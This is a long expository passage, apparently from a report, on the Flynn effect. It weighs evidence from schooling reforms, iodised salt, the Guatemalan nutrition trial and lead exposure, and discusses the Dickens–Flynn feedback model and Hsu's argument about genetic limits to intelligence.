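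The group found no weakening in a later study, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the entrance tests of 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers from 1992 to 2016. Scores rose on most subtests, but neither the share of variation that a single factor explained nor the gap between each recruit's best and worst subtest changed systematically.

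This result is weak evidence against the specialisation theory. The sample was small, and the number of subtests dropped over the years from twelve to ten and then to three. The sample also contained only people who had passed a demanding selection. Such a group varies less than the general population, which lowers correlations from the start and makes a further fall harder to detect. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues add that such recruits may already be specialists.

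The correlations could also have weakened without specialisation. In the German-speaking samples from 2005 and 2024, the lowest scorers gained most, which would narrow the differences between people. Suppose two subtests each correlate at 0.8 with general ability, and therefore at 0.64 with each other. If the standard deviation of general ability shrinks by a fifth and nothing else changes, the correlation between the subtests falls to 0.53. The spread of Danish conscripts' scores shrank by about a fifth between the cohorts of 1940 and 1980. Better schooling for the weakest pupils could therefore weaken the correlations without making anyone's abilities more uneven. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing may have contributed to the decline.

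Whichever explanation is right, weaker correlations do not show whether average general ability rose or fell. Giangrande and colleagues make this point about the whole line of research. A population could become both more specialised and more able.

### Flynn's account: new habits of mind

Flynn expected gains to differ between subtests because he thought they came from a change in how people used their minds. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), he argued that people in 1900 mostly reasoned about concrete things they could use, and that over the twentieth century people learned, through schools, science and office work, to sort things into abstract classes and to reason about situations they had never met.

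Flynn's best-known example is based on the Similarities subtest, which asks what two things have in common. A child today who is asked about dogs and rabbits answers that both are mammals. Flynn thought that an American in 1900 would more likely have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer is true, and more useful to a farmer, but it earns no marks because the test is scored on classification.

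Flynn's discussion of hypothetical reasoning drew on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with villagers in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, then asked whether the city has camels. One villager replied that he had never seen German villages and did not know. He could presumably have made the inference, but he saw no reason to answer a question about a place he knew nothing about. Someone with that attitude would do badly on Raven's matrices, where the shapes stand for nothing and the only task is to find the rule.

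Flynn added that the modern world supplies ready-made concepts, such as "percentage", "placebo" and "natural selection", that let ordinary people follow arguments once open only to specialists. He called these concepts shorthand abstractions. They are easy to learn and, once common, spread through conversation as well as school.

On this account, "Has intelligence risen?" is a bad question because it combines three separate questions: how the brain works, how individuals compare with one another, and which mental skills a society encourages over time. The general factor applies to comparing individuals, so Flynn objected to using it to judge the history of a society. He preferred to ask which skills had improved and what people could now do with them.

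One good test of such a theory is whether it predicts which questions will show the largest gains. The psychologists Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum proposed that later generations had become more inclined to match objects by their roles in a pattern, even when the objects look nothing alike. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* applies the idea to two tests in which people continue a series of letters or words, comparing generations at the same age. The theory predicted where the tests would fail measurement invariance, including which items within a test gained most. This supports Flynn's general view, since a uniform increase in mental power would not explain why those items in particular gained most.

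The Louisville results support Flynn only in part. Children's scores on Similarities fell with each new edition of the Wechsler test, as they would if the habit of classification were spreading. Among eight-year-olds, they fell 17.7 IQ points over two changes of edition, the largest such drop on any subtest. But when children were compared by date of birth, the largest gain was on Coding, at 5.2 points a decade. Copying symbols quickly requires neither classification nor hypothetical reasoning, so Flynn's two habits cannot be the whole explanation.

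### Whether the gains are hollow

Sceptics call score gains hollow when they do not reflect the general factor. Cremieux takes this furthest, arguing from the Norwegian results that the population's intelligence has barely changed beyond what demographic shifts would predict. On this view, there is no real rise in intelligence for most of the usual explanations, including education and nutrition, to account for.

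A failed invariance test cannot establish that conclusion. Suppose that the children in the invented test average 27 on figures, 20 on words and 20 on arithmetic. Two different histories could have produced these averages. In the first, general ability stayed the same and the figures intercept rose by 7 points. In the second, ability rose by a full standard deviation, adding 4 points to figures and 5 each to words and arithmetic. Practice with puzzles then added another 3 points to figures, while outdated words lowered the words score by 5 and less drilling lowered the arithmetic score by 5.

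Three subtests supply only three changes in average score, but the model has four unknowns (three intercepts and the average of general ability), so infinitely many combinations fit. To get one answer, researchers must assume that at least one intercept stayed the same, or make some equivalent assumption, and the answer depends on which one they choose. The explanations offered for Norway's later losses make such assumptions harder to defend. If words from the 1950s have gone out of date, they were presumably becoming dated before 1993 too, and may have hidden some real improvement during the rise. An exact cancellation, as in the example, would be a remarkable coincidence, but a partial one is easy to believe. The Norwegian data therefore leave the change in general ability unknown and do not show that it was zero.

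A subtest is biased, in this technical sense, if people with the same general ability score differently on it, but the extra points may still come from a real skill. Andrzejewski and colleagues tested each of their six subtests for invariance, item by item, and found all six invariant between 2011 and 2018. So Austrians did become better at number series and verbal analogies, whether or not their general ability rose.

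For a related reason, Giangrande and colleagues reject the claim that the gains are hollow. Iodine deficiency and fetal alcohol syndrome damage some abilities more than others, in a pattern that doesn't follow the general factor, yet the damage is real. They argue that improvements can be real without following the general factor too. They also point out that the general factor is a statistical summary and need not be a single thing in the mind. According to mutualism, a rival theory, abilities correlate because each helps the others develop.

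This defence shows that gains in particular skills can matter, but it doesn't show that general ability rose. The forecasting argument requires evidence about general ability, or at least about something as broad. If most of the gains came from particular skills, a century of rising scores is poor evidence that better environments can raise general ability by 30 points, and the recent plateau is equally poor evidence that they have raised it as far as they can. Studies that vary one condition, such as the length of schooling, and measure which abilities change would provide better evidence.

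## Trials and natural experiments on schooling and nutrition

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests. Hegelund and colleagues report that among the Danish conscripts, IQ correlated with years of education at 0.66, but with height at only 0.26. Part of the link with education arises because children who score well early tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with early leavers cannot isolate the effect of schooling. Researchers need cases in which something other than ability determined how long pupils stayed. Studies of nutrition face a similar problem, since well-fed children usually have richer and better-educated parents.

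### Three ways to isolate the effect of schooling

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering 615,812 people. All the estimates concern schooling after age six. The underlying studies deal with selection in three ways.

Some studies use two test scores for each person, one from before their schooling diverged, usually at about age 12, and one from later in life. Researchers compare people with the same early score to see whether those who stayed in education longer did better on the later test.

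Other studies use reforms that raised the school-leaving age. Pupils born just before the cutoff could leave at 14, for example, while those born just after it had to stay until 15. Which rule applied depended on a pupil's date of birth, not on ability.

The remaining studies use the cutoff date for starting school. Two children born a day apart, on either side of the date, are a school year apart. Scores rise smoothly with age, so a jump at the cutoff must come from the extra year in class. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children aged about 10 to 12, a year of school raised scores roughly twice as much as a year of age.

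| Comparison | People | Average age at the final test | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same early score, different schooling | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Before and after a reform | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Either side of a school-entry date | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Publication bias is the tendency of journals to print positive results. The correction estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

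The estimate of 5.2 points is the least useful for explaining the Flynn effect. The children took the tests while they were still at school, and nearly half of the estimates came from tests of reading, arithmetic or other things that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed such children into adulthood. These studies don't show that the yearly gains last long enough to add up, so the estimate doesn't imply that twelve years of school would add 62 points.

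The gains in the other two groups of studies lasted at least in part. In studies that controlled for an early score, the benefit of an extra year of schooling shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. The reform studies showed no decline with age. Their average gain of 2.1 points has a wide margin of error, from about 0.9 to 3.2, and applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as the law allowed. They are the relevant group here, though, because much of the twentieth century's extra schooling went to pupils who would once have left early.

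### The Norwegian reform

Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities made the change in different years, so two boys of the same age could face different rules depending on where they lived. Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used the IQ scores of more than 100,000 of these men, who were tested for the military draft at about age 19.

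Across the reform, the average IQ of men born between 1950 and 1958 rose by only 0.6 points, according to Newsday. The rise was small because most boys would have stayed past the seventh year anyway. To find the effect of a year of school, Brinch and Galloway in essence divided one change by another:

effect of one year = rise in average IQ ÷ rise in average years of schooling

The estimated gain was 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling. The reform raised the average score by 0.6 points, and 0.6 ÷ 3.7 is about 0.16 years, so it added roughly two months to the average boy's schooling. If each affected boy stayed two extra years, the reform changed the schooling of only about 8 boys in 100.

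This method, called instrumental variables, works only if the reform influenced IQ solely by keeping boys in school longer. Suppose the municipalities also hired better teachers, and this accounted for 0.2 of the 0.6 points. The effect of a year would then be 0.4 ÷ 0.16, or 2.5 points. Because the divisor is small, minor side effects of a reform can distort the estimate considerably. That is a reason to prefer the pooled figure of 2.1 points to the Norwegian one, although the Norwegian study remains good evidence that scores can still rise in adolescence.

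### General ability or particular skills

School raises test scores, but that does not show whether it raises general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70, they took ten tests of memory, reasoning and speed. The researchers compared three models. In the first, education raised scores only by raising general ability. In the second, it also affected some tests directly, and in the third, it had only direct effects.

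The model with only direct effects fitted best. On seven of the ten tests, people with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, most clearly in recalling a story. They had no such advantage on the other three, which involved holding a sequence in mind and often rearranging it.

This is good evidence that the benefits of school do not follow the general factor. It is weaker evidence that school leaves general ability unchanged, for the same reason that the Norwegian conscripts' scores were inconclusive. A model with a general gain and nine direct effects would fit the data exactly as well as one with ten direct effects alone. Among the models Ritchie and colleagues compared, those with a general gain allowed direct effects on at most two tests.

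*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) seems to contradict them. The study applied the school-entry method to 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school raised crystallised ability by 0.22 standard deviations, or 3.3 IQ points, and fluid ability by 0.14, or 2.1 points. It also raised general factor scores by about 0.14 standard deviations. But a factor score is a weighted sum of test scores, so it rises whenever enough separate skills improve. Both results are compatible with schools teaching a wide range of skills that help on most tests.

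*Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in the school-leaving age to show that longer schooling makes people better at finding their way in a video game. Few schools teach navigation, so the improvement probably came from something more general, such as practice in reading diagrams or persisting with an unfamiliar task.

*No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025), a natural experiment with thousands of people, found no lasting structural difference from extra schooling. This is what one would expect if school mainly teaches people to use the brains they have, although a scan of overall structure could miss changes in the connections between individual cells.

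### University adds less

No government has made university compulsory, so researchers have no reform to study and have to compare people with similar childhood scores instead. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) showed that this method exaggerates the benefit of higher education. They reanalysed data on 6,766 Britons born in 1970, who took an intelligence test at 10 and a numeracy test at 34. Their definition of higher education included any study after the exams taken at 16, even the two years leading to A-levels, the British school-leaving exams.

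The usual method gave a gain of 0.87 points a year. Its weakness is that a score at age 10 is an imperfect guide to ability at 16. Eriksson and colleagues estimate that the two correlate at 0.84. By their estimates, people who went on to get degrees and people who stopped their education at 16 already differed by 14.3 points at that age, but the test at 10 would show a gap of only 0.84 × 14.3 = 12 points.

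The error grows when researchers use the childhood gap to predict the adult one. Each point of true ability at 16 added about 0.62 points to the adult score, so differences in ability at 16 accounted for 8.9 points of the adult gap. The usual method counted only 0.47 points for each point of the childhood score, or 5.6 in all. It wrongly attributed the remaining 3 points or so to the six years of university, or about half a point a year.

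Correcting this error lowered the estimate to 0.36. The numeracy test also had too few hard questions to separate the best scorers, and allowing for that raised the estimate to 0.42 (margin of error 0.27 to 0.57). People who stayed for two extra years scored 1.3 points above what a constant yearly gain would predict, so most of the benefit probably comes early. Numeracy is only one part of intelligence, and the correction may differ in other data. But the same flaw affects every study that relies on an earlier score, so the pooled figure of 1.2 points is probably also too high.

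### Iodine in American salt

The thyroid uses iodine to make hormones that a fetus needs for brain development. A shortage early in pregnancy causes permanent damage. Glaciers had stripped iodine from the soil around the Great Lakes and in the American Northwest, and many people there had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. Army doctors who examined recruits during the First World War recorded where goitre was common.

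Salt producers began adding iodine in 1924. By 1930 iodised salt outsold plain salt by eight to one, according to *When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018). Children born after the change in regions where goitre was common should therefore have done better than those born just before it, while children in iodine-rich regions should not have.

Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2013), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, looked for this pattern in the records of about 2.3 million white men who enlisted around the Second World War. The records mostly lack test scores, but they show which men went to the Army Air Forces. Until the end of 1943, the army generally gave the Air Forces more than their share of high scorers. For three months in 1943, clerks entered test scores in the column meant for weight. In those entries, men sent to the Air Forces averaged 124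 on the army's test, compared with 98 for everyone else.

In the quarter of regions with the most goitre, the chance of joining the Air Forces rose by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points for men born in 1925 and 1926, relative to men from other regions. The overall chance was about 14 percent. To turn this into IQ points, Feyrer and colleagues modelled how the Air Forces chose recruits and calculated how much the chance would rise for different gains:

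| IQ gain in the deficient regions | Rise in the chance of joining the Air Forces, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 6.5 |

They settled on a gain of about 15 points for the most deficient quarter of the population. That averages 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points across the whole country (they give 3.5), or roughly one decade of the Flynn effect.

The 15-point figure is uncertain. The smallest estimate, 2.5 percentage points, corresponds to a gain of about 9 IQ points and a national gain of about 2. Feyrer and colleagues dismiss the largest estimate as implausibly large. They chose 15 partly because it was close to the 13.5-point difference found in older comparisons of iodine-deficient and other populations.

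The evidence that iodine had some effect is much stronger. Feyrer and colleagues repeated the analysis with 58 other disorders in place of goitre. Only six showed the same pattern, and each of those had a possible link to iodine or the thyroid. Adhvaryu and colleagues applied a similar method to census data and found that iodised salt raised incomes by 11 percent, mainly because more young women took jobs. It lengthened schooling by only about two weeks, so extra education explains little of the gain. The sudden increase in iodine also led to at least 10,000 deaths from thyroid disease between 1925 and 1942, mostly among older people.

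Iodine cannot explain the steady rise in American IQ scores between 1932 and 1978. By the mid-1940s, nearly every schoolchild had been born after iodised salt came on the market, so the salt could not raise children's scores any further. Yet those scores kept rising at the same rate for another thirty years.

### Four villages in Guatemala

To learn whether a general shortage of food impairs mental development, the Institute of Nutrition of Central America and Panama ran a trial in eastern Guatemala from 1969 to 1977. The researchers chose two pairs of poor villages, matched by size, from about 300 communities. They randomly assigned one village in each pair to receive atole, a gruel with 11.5 grams of protein and 163 calories a cup, and the other to receive fresco, a sweet drink with 59 calories a cup and no protein. Both drinks contained the same vitamins and minerals. Each village had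 a centre that served its drink twice a day, so children in all four had the same chance to meet other people.

Ramírez-Luzuriaga, DiGirolamo and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of enhanced nutrition and psychosocial stimulation in early childhood*, followed the children into middle age. They focused on those who had access to a drink from conception to the age of two, and compared them with children born too early or too late to have it throughout that period:

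effect = (difference by exposure in atole villages) − (difference by exposure in fresco villages)

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between villages and any change that affected them all equally. At ages 26 to 42, adults who had been fully exposed to atole scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on reading, vocabulary and Raven's matrices. That is equivalent to 5 IQ points, but the margin of error runs from a 2-point loss to a 12-point gain.

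Later results were less consistent. When participants were between 40 and 57, full exposure made no clear difference to their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Partial exposure improved working memory, which is odd if more food in infancy is better. Other trials have found much smaller effects. Ramírez-Luzuriaga and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which food supplements raised young children's cognitive scores by 0.06 standard deviations, or about 1 point, though many of those children were probably better nourished to begin with.

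The trial's main weakness is that it had only four villages. They were grouped into two pairs, and one village in each pair received atole, so there were four possible ways to assign the drinks. Even if both atole villages had done better, chance alone would produce that result one time in four. More than two thousand children took part, but a good teacher or a bad harvest affects a whole village at once. The published margins of error account for similarities within families but not within villages, so they understate the true uncertainty.

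*What determines adult cognitive skills?* (Behrman, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) used the same villages to separate the effects of food and school. The researchers used height at age six as a proxy for early nutrition and isolated its effect through events outside the families' control, such as the supplements and an earthquake. Better early nutrition raised adults' scores on non-verbal tests. Schooling raised only verbal scores, and years in a skilled job raised both verbal and non-verbal scores.

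Behrman and colleagues connect this to the Flynn effect, in which non-verbal scores rose most. But the evidence on schooling conflicts. In the school-reform studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled, an extra year of school raised fluid scores by 2.3 points and crystallised scores by 1.0, though the difference could be due to chance. The Guatemalans averaged about five years of school, and a few years of basic literacy may improve abstract reasoning less than the later years that European reforms added.

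### Food, height and lead

The psychologist Richard Lynn argued that better nutrition was the main cause of the Flynn effect. People grew taller in the same decades that IQ scores rose, and Lynn thought better food had improved both body and brain. He also pointed out that babies' scores on tests of early development had risen about as fast as IQ. School could not have caused the babies' gains, but smaller families and more attentive parents might have.

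Height and IQ rose together in the Danish records. Between the cohorts of 1940 and 1980, average height rose from 175 to 180 centimetres and average IQ rose by 8.9 points. The correlation between height and IQ among individuals suggests a smaller role for nutrition than this parallel does. If the standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimetres, a rise of 5 centimetres is 0.7 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.26, that predicts an IQ gain of 0.7 × 0.26 × 15, or slightly under 3 points. This estimate is rough. Genes explain most of the variation in height within a generation, so the correlation may understate the effect of a change in everyone's diet. It may also overstate the effect, because tall men tend to come from better-off families.

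Flynn rejected the nutrition theory in 2009. He argued that if better food had caused the gains, the poorest should have gained most, because the rich already ate well. He said British results on Raven's matrices did not consistently show this. In Norway, height increased more in the taller half of the population, but IQ increased more in the lower-scoring half. A single improvement in diet would be unlikely to affect height and IQ so differently. He had also noted that the Dutch IQ trend did not dip for men who were in the womb or newly born during the famine of 1944–45.

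These objections count against nutrition as the main cause, but it may still have made a smaller contribution. The Dutch famine lasted only months, so it is weak evidence about the effects of poor nutrition throughout childhood. In Denmark the spread of scores narrowed as the average rose, as Lynn's theory predicts, but better schools for the weakest pupils would have had the same effect. Nutrition probably mattered most in places and periods of real deprivation. It is unlikely to have produced gains of 20 points in a generation in the post-war Netherlands.

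Unlike a nutrient, lead is harmful, so removing it helps. Feyrer and colleagues cite a study by Ferrie, Rolf and Troesken (2012), which found that American recruits in the Second World War scored lower if they had been exposed to more lead from water pipes. Refiners then added lead to petrol for decades, and exposure from traffic grew until about 1970. Lead was therefore probably holding American scores down for much of the century, even as they rose. Its removal would have helped people born later, when the gains in many rich countries were already slowing.

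### How much of a 30-point rise these causes explain

At three points a decade, IQ scores rise 30 points in a century. A rough estimate of how much of that rise the measured causes could explain assumes that the average person in a rich country gained six years of education over the century, four before age 16 and two after, and that a quarter of the population had been short of iodine, as in the United States.

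For schooling before 16, the low estimate uses the reform studies' average after correction for publication bias, the middle estimate uses the uncorrected average, and the high estimate uses the Norwegian result. For study after 16, the low and middle estimates use Eriksson and colleagues' 0.4 points, and the high estimate uses the pooled 1.2. For early feeding, the low estimate is zero, since the Guatemalan result may be due to chance. The middle estimate assumes that a quarter of the population had once been as badly fed as the Guatemalan children, and the high estimate assumes that half had been. Both assume a gain of 5.1 points for each person in that group.

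| Cause | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more years of school before 16 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Two more years of study after 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Iodine | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Early feeding | 0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Total, in IQ points | 8.5 | 14.3 | 23.6 |

On these assumptions, the measured causes explain between about a quarter and four-fifths of the rise, with a middle estimate of just under half. The high estimate is hard to believe because it assumes that every added year of schooling had the same effect as a year added by one unusually successful reform. But the middle estimate could be too low, because most reforms added a year or two in adolescence, and a year of primary school may raise scores more for a child who would otherwise have had no schooling.

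The Danish figures are similar over a shorter period. Median schooling rose from 9 to 11 years between the 1940 and 1980 cohorts. At 2.1 points per year of schooling, this increase explains 4.2 of the 8.9 points gained.

The fastest rises are much harder to explain in this way. Schooling would have had to lengthen by nearly ten years in one generation to produce the Dutch gain of about 20 points in 30 years, at 2.1 points per year of schooling, or by more than five years at the Norwegian rate. Other causes must have contributed. Candidates include better teaching, fewer childhood infections, smaller families and the new habits of thought that Flynn described, but nobody has measured their effects as directly. Small gains may also have grown through feedback, as people who became more able sought out more demanding schools, jobs and company.

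### Why the gains run out

The gain from ending a deficiency is simple to calculate:

rise in the average = share of people deficient × gain for each of them

In the United States, the share of people deficient in iodine fell from a quarter to almost nothing within a few years. The resulting gain of 3.75 IQ points could happen only once, because more iodine would not have made people who already had enough any smarter. Gains from ending hunger and lead exposure are limited in the same way.

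Schooling has practical limits, though no such natural end point. After Norway finished its reform in 1972, every pupil had to stay for nine years, and average schooling could rise further only if people chose to stay longer or the law changed again. If Danish schooling kept growing by two years every four decades, in two more centuries the median would reach 21 years of schooling, and people would leave education in their late twenties.

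The gain from each extra year of schooling would probably shrink long before that. If schooling lengthens by half a year per decade and the extra time goes to pupils who would otherwise have left early, average IQ rises by about 1 point a decade, using the reform estimate of 2.1 points per year. If the extra time goes to students over 16, who gain 0.4 points per year, the average rises by only 0.2 points a decade. Most of schooling's contribution to the Flynn effect could therefore disappear even while people kept studying for longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected such a plateau but knew of no rigorous study that had tested for one.

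A slowdown in test score gains would not prove that people had reached a biological limit, since scores also level off when conditions stop improving. Researchers could study the effects of iodine and years of schooling because salt companies and governments happened to change how much of each people received. No country has given every child a private tutor, for instance, so researchers have no natural experiment from which to measure the effect.

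Some influences also seem able to raise scores further, at least in poorer countries. Ramírez-Luzuriaga and colleagues cite pooled trials in which teaching parents to respond to and play with their young children raised the children's scores on developmental tests by about 0.4 standard deviations, several times the effect of food supplements. But gains from programmes for very young children often fade by early adulthood, so these may not lead to higher adult scores.

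If intelligence had a biological ceiling, people who already have the best conditions should gain least from further improvement. Judd and colleagues' data allow a partial test, because they include each child's family circumstances and polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. An extra year of school helped children about equally whether their homes were rich or poor and whether their polygenic scores were high or low. Any difference was probably smaller than 0.05 standard deviations, or less than one IQ point. Even the most advantaged ten-year-olds were evidently not close to a limit, although children of that age are still developing and an adult limit might not yet affect them.

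The results for higher education fit the idea of a ceiling better, since adults who had already studied for two years past 16 seemed to gain little from further study. But that study tested only numeracy, and university courses are specialised, so a history student may learn a great deal in her third year without getting better at arithmetic.

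## Genetic studies of how far human ability could rise

In twin and adoption studies, genes account for most of the differences in adult IQ. Average scores can still rise when heritability is high, but a rise as large as the Flynn effect is hard to explain. Suppose genes account for 75 percent of the variance in scores, the figure Jensen used. Environments then account for 25 percent, and the standard deviation of their effects is 15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points. The Dutch gain of 20 points in a generation is 2.7 of these standard deviations. By this calculation, the average conscript of 1982 must have had a better environment than all but about 1 in 260 of the conscripts of 1952.

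The physicist Stephen Hsu's answer, in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), is that twin studies cover people who grew up in fairly similar conditions, nearly all with years of compulsory schooling. American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of school, so their environments lay outside the range researchers used to calculate the 7.5 points. This accounts well for the long American rise but less well for the Dutch one, which was too fast for longer schooling to explain.

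### How small advantages grow

Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, proposed a different answer based on the fact that ability also shapes environment. A girl who finds reading slightly easier than her classmates reads more, joins a more demanding class and improves further. Her genes gave her only the small initial advantage, but a twin study would attribute the whole result to them, because an identical twin raised elsewhere would probably have ended up in similar classes.

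The economist William Dickens later wrote the model as a pair of equations in *What is g?* (2007). A simplified version, with everything measured from the average, is:

ability this year = genes + environment this year

environment this year = b × ability last year + outside influences this year

Suppose b, the strength of the feedback from ability to environment, is two-thirds. A genetic advantage of one unit lasts for life, so its effect builds up to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 units. If an inspiring teacher adds one unit for a single year, the effect shrinks to 0.67 units the next year and 0.44 the year after.

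This difference can make the environment look weak. Suppose genes and each year's outside influences both have a standard deviation of one unit across people. After the feedback, the genetic part of ability has a variance of 3² = 9. The outside influences change at random from year to year, so their part has a variance of only 1 + 4/9 + 16/81 + … = 1.8. Heritability is then 9 ÷ 10.8, or 83 percent, even though the two were equally strong at the start.

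Suppose everyone's outside influences permanently improve by one unit. The gain builds up just as a genetic advantage does, and average ability rises by 3 units. Because the standard deviation of ability is √10.8 ≈ 3.3 units, that is a rise of almost 14 IQ points. A modest but lasting change in conditions can therefore produce a large gain in a trait that looks overwhelmingly genetic.

Other people strengthen the effect. In a summary of the paper under the same title, Flynn and Dickens (2001) use the example of basketball, which became more popular once it was on television. More people played, a few learned to shoot with either hand, others copied them, and anyone who wanted to stand out then had to learn something harder. Dickens and Flynn call this the social multiplier. If a person's environment also improves by s units for each unit of average ability in society, then

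rise in the average = lasting outside improvement ÷ (1 − b − s)

With b at two-thirds and s at one-sixth, society multiplies the initial improvement by six, so a gain of 20 IQ points would need an initial improvement worth only 3.3 points.

The model also explains why children's gains from enrichment programmes tend to fade. Once a programme ends, a child's surroundings no longer support the higher level of ability, and the feedback runs in reverse.

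In *What is g?*, Dickens extends the model to many abilities. People who are good at any mental skill tend to enter schools and jobs that exercise all mental skills, so the skills become correlated even if no single property of the brain connects them. But gains over time need not follow the general factor, because society may start to demand more of one skill than of others. Similarly, if basketball games became twice as long, players would improve more in endurance than in shooting. This explanation fits the uneven gains on the Wechsler subtests.

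### Objections to the feedback model

Rowe and Rodgers (2002) raised the main objection in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*. They argued that models of this kind typically imply large changes in the spread of IQ scores, whereas historically the average rose without any substantial change in spread.

How strong the objection is depends on which part of the model changed. If modern life matched people to environments more closely, b would have risen. In the example above, raising b from two-thirds to three-quarters would widen the spread of ability by 30 percent, but the spread of Danish conscripts' scores narrowed. If b stayed the same and everyone's conditions improved equally, the average would rise without changing the spread. The test records are therefore evidence against closer matching as the cause of the gains, but not against feedback itself.

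Other critics called the social multiplier vague and circular, because it has average IQ raising individual IQ, which in turn raises average IQ. Dickens (2009) replied in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)* that scientists routinely solve systems of equations in which two things cause each other, and that economists already estimate how much people's achievements depend on those around them. He also answered the complaint that the multiplier cannot predict whether IQ will rise or fall, saying it was never meant to, because the direction depends on the change that sets it off.

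That answer is fair, but it shows only that small causes could have been enough to produce the Flynn effect, without identifying them. The model also works in both directions, so a slight but lasting deterioration in conditions could lower scores by several points. In a review of the wider evidence, Sauce and Matzel similarly argue that standard methods underestimate how far genes and environments work together, and so exaggerate the purely genetic share. None of this shows where a ceiling on ability would lie, because the model's equations contain no maximum.

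### Unused combinations of genes

Hsu argues that genetic variants already present in the human population could combine to produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

The argument assumes that intelligence depends on a very large number of genetic variants, perhaps 10,000, each with a tiny effect, and that these effects simply add up. The number of favourable variants a person has then varies much like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. Nearly everyone ends up close to the average, because favourable and unfavourable variants mostly cancel out. Someone could in principle have nearly all the favourable variants, but this is so improbable that no human population has been large enough to make it likely.

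Hsu estimates that human ability could rise by roughly √N standard deviations, where N is the number of genetic variants that affect it. With 10,000 variants, that would be roughly 100 standard deviations. He places the mathematician John von Neumann, whom several Nobel laureates considered the quickest mind they had met, about 6 standard deviations above average.

The figure of 100 does not account for how common each variant is. In his own more detailed example, the unfavourable version of each variant occurs in only a tenth of cases, so the average person has 9,000 favourable variants and 1,000 unfavourable ones. One standard deviation is then about √1,000, or 32 variants, and a person with none of the unfavourable variants would be 1,000 ÷ √1,000, or about 32, standard deviations above average. If some variants matter much more than others, the possible gain is smaller still.

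Even 32 standard deviations would mean an IQ of about 580, far beyond the range the scale covers. The estimate of 10,000 variants is also shaky because it came from unpublished comparisons of several thousand people's DNA, in which the noise was somewhat larger than the signal. But the conclusion that today's range is not the maximum doesn't depend on the exact number, since the same calculation with only 1,000 variants would still leave 10 standard deviations of room.

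### Interactions, trade-offs and the record of breeding

The assumption that effects add up has good support within the present range. In figures that Hsu reproduces, the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77 and those of ordinary siblings raised apart at 0.38. The second correlation is about half the first, as expected if effects add up, because siblings share half as much of their variable DNA as identical twins. The samples were small, with 87 and 144 pairs.

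He also gives a reason why interactions between genes would be hard to detect. If two variants each occur in a tenth of cases, they occur together in only a hundredth, so any special effect of the pair adds little to the differences among people. Evolution also works mainly through effects that add up, because sexual reproduction breaks up favourable combinations before they can spread.

However, a relationship that looks linear within today's range can curve beyond it. Suppose that removing the first unfavourable variant brings the full benefit, and that the benefit of each further removal shrinks steadily until the thousandth brings none. Someone with 100 fewer unfavourable variants than average, near the top of today's range, would still get 95 percent of the gain that simple addition predicts. Researchers could easily miss a shortfall that small. Removing all 1,000 would bring half the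 predicted gain, or 16 standard deviations instead of 32. If the benefit instead shrank steadily to zero by the 200th removal, the total gain would be about 3 standard deviations, and people that far above average already exist.

Trade-offs between traits are another reason for doubt. A variant that raises intelligence may also increase the risk of some illness or use more energy, and natural selection could then have preserved the alternative variant. Hsu assumes instead that most variants that lower intelligence are rare because they are harmful and selection is slowly removing them. His data gave this some support. Pairs of people with below-average ability differed at more places in their DNA than pairs with above-average ability, as expected if low scorers carried more rare, harmful variants. If he is right, removing these variants might also improve health. But if many of them have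 hidden benefits, the genome with the highest predicted intelligence might not allow a person to be healthy or even survive.

Breeders have tested how far selection can move a trait. Researchers began selecting maize for its oil content in the late nineteenth century and have continued for more than 100 generations. According to the geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, the lines bred for high and low oil now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection is still making progress. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. Dairy farmers can predict milk yield by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, and researchers expect the herds to keep improving for many generations.

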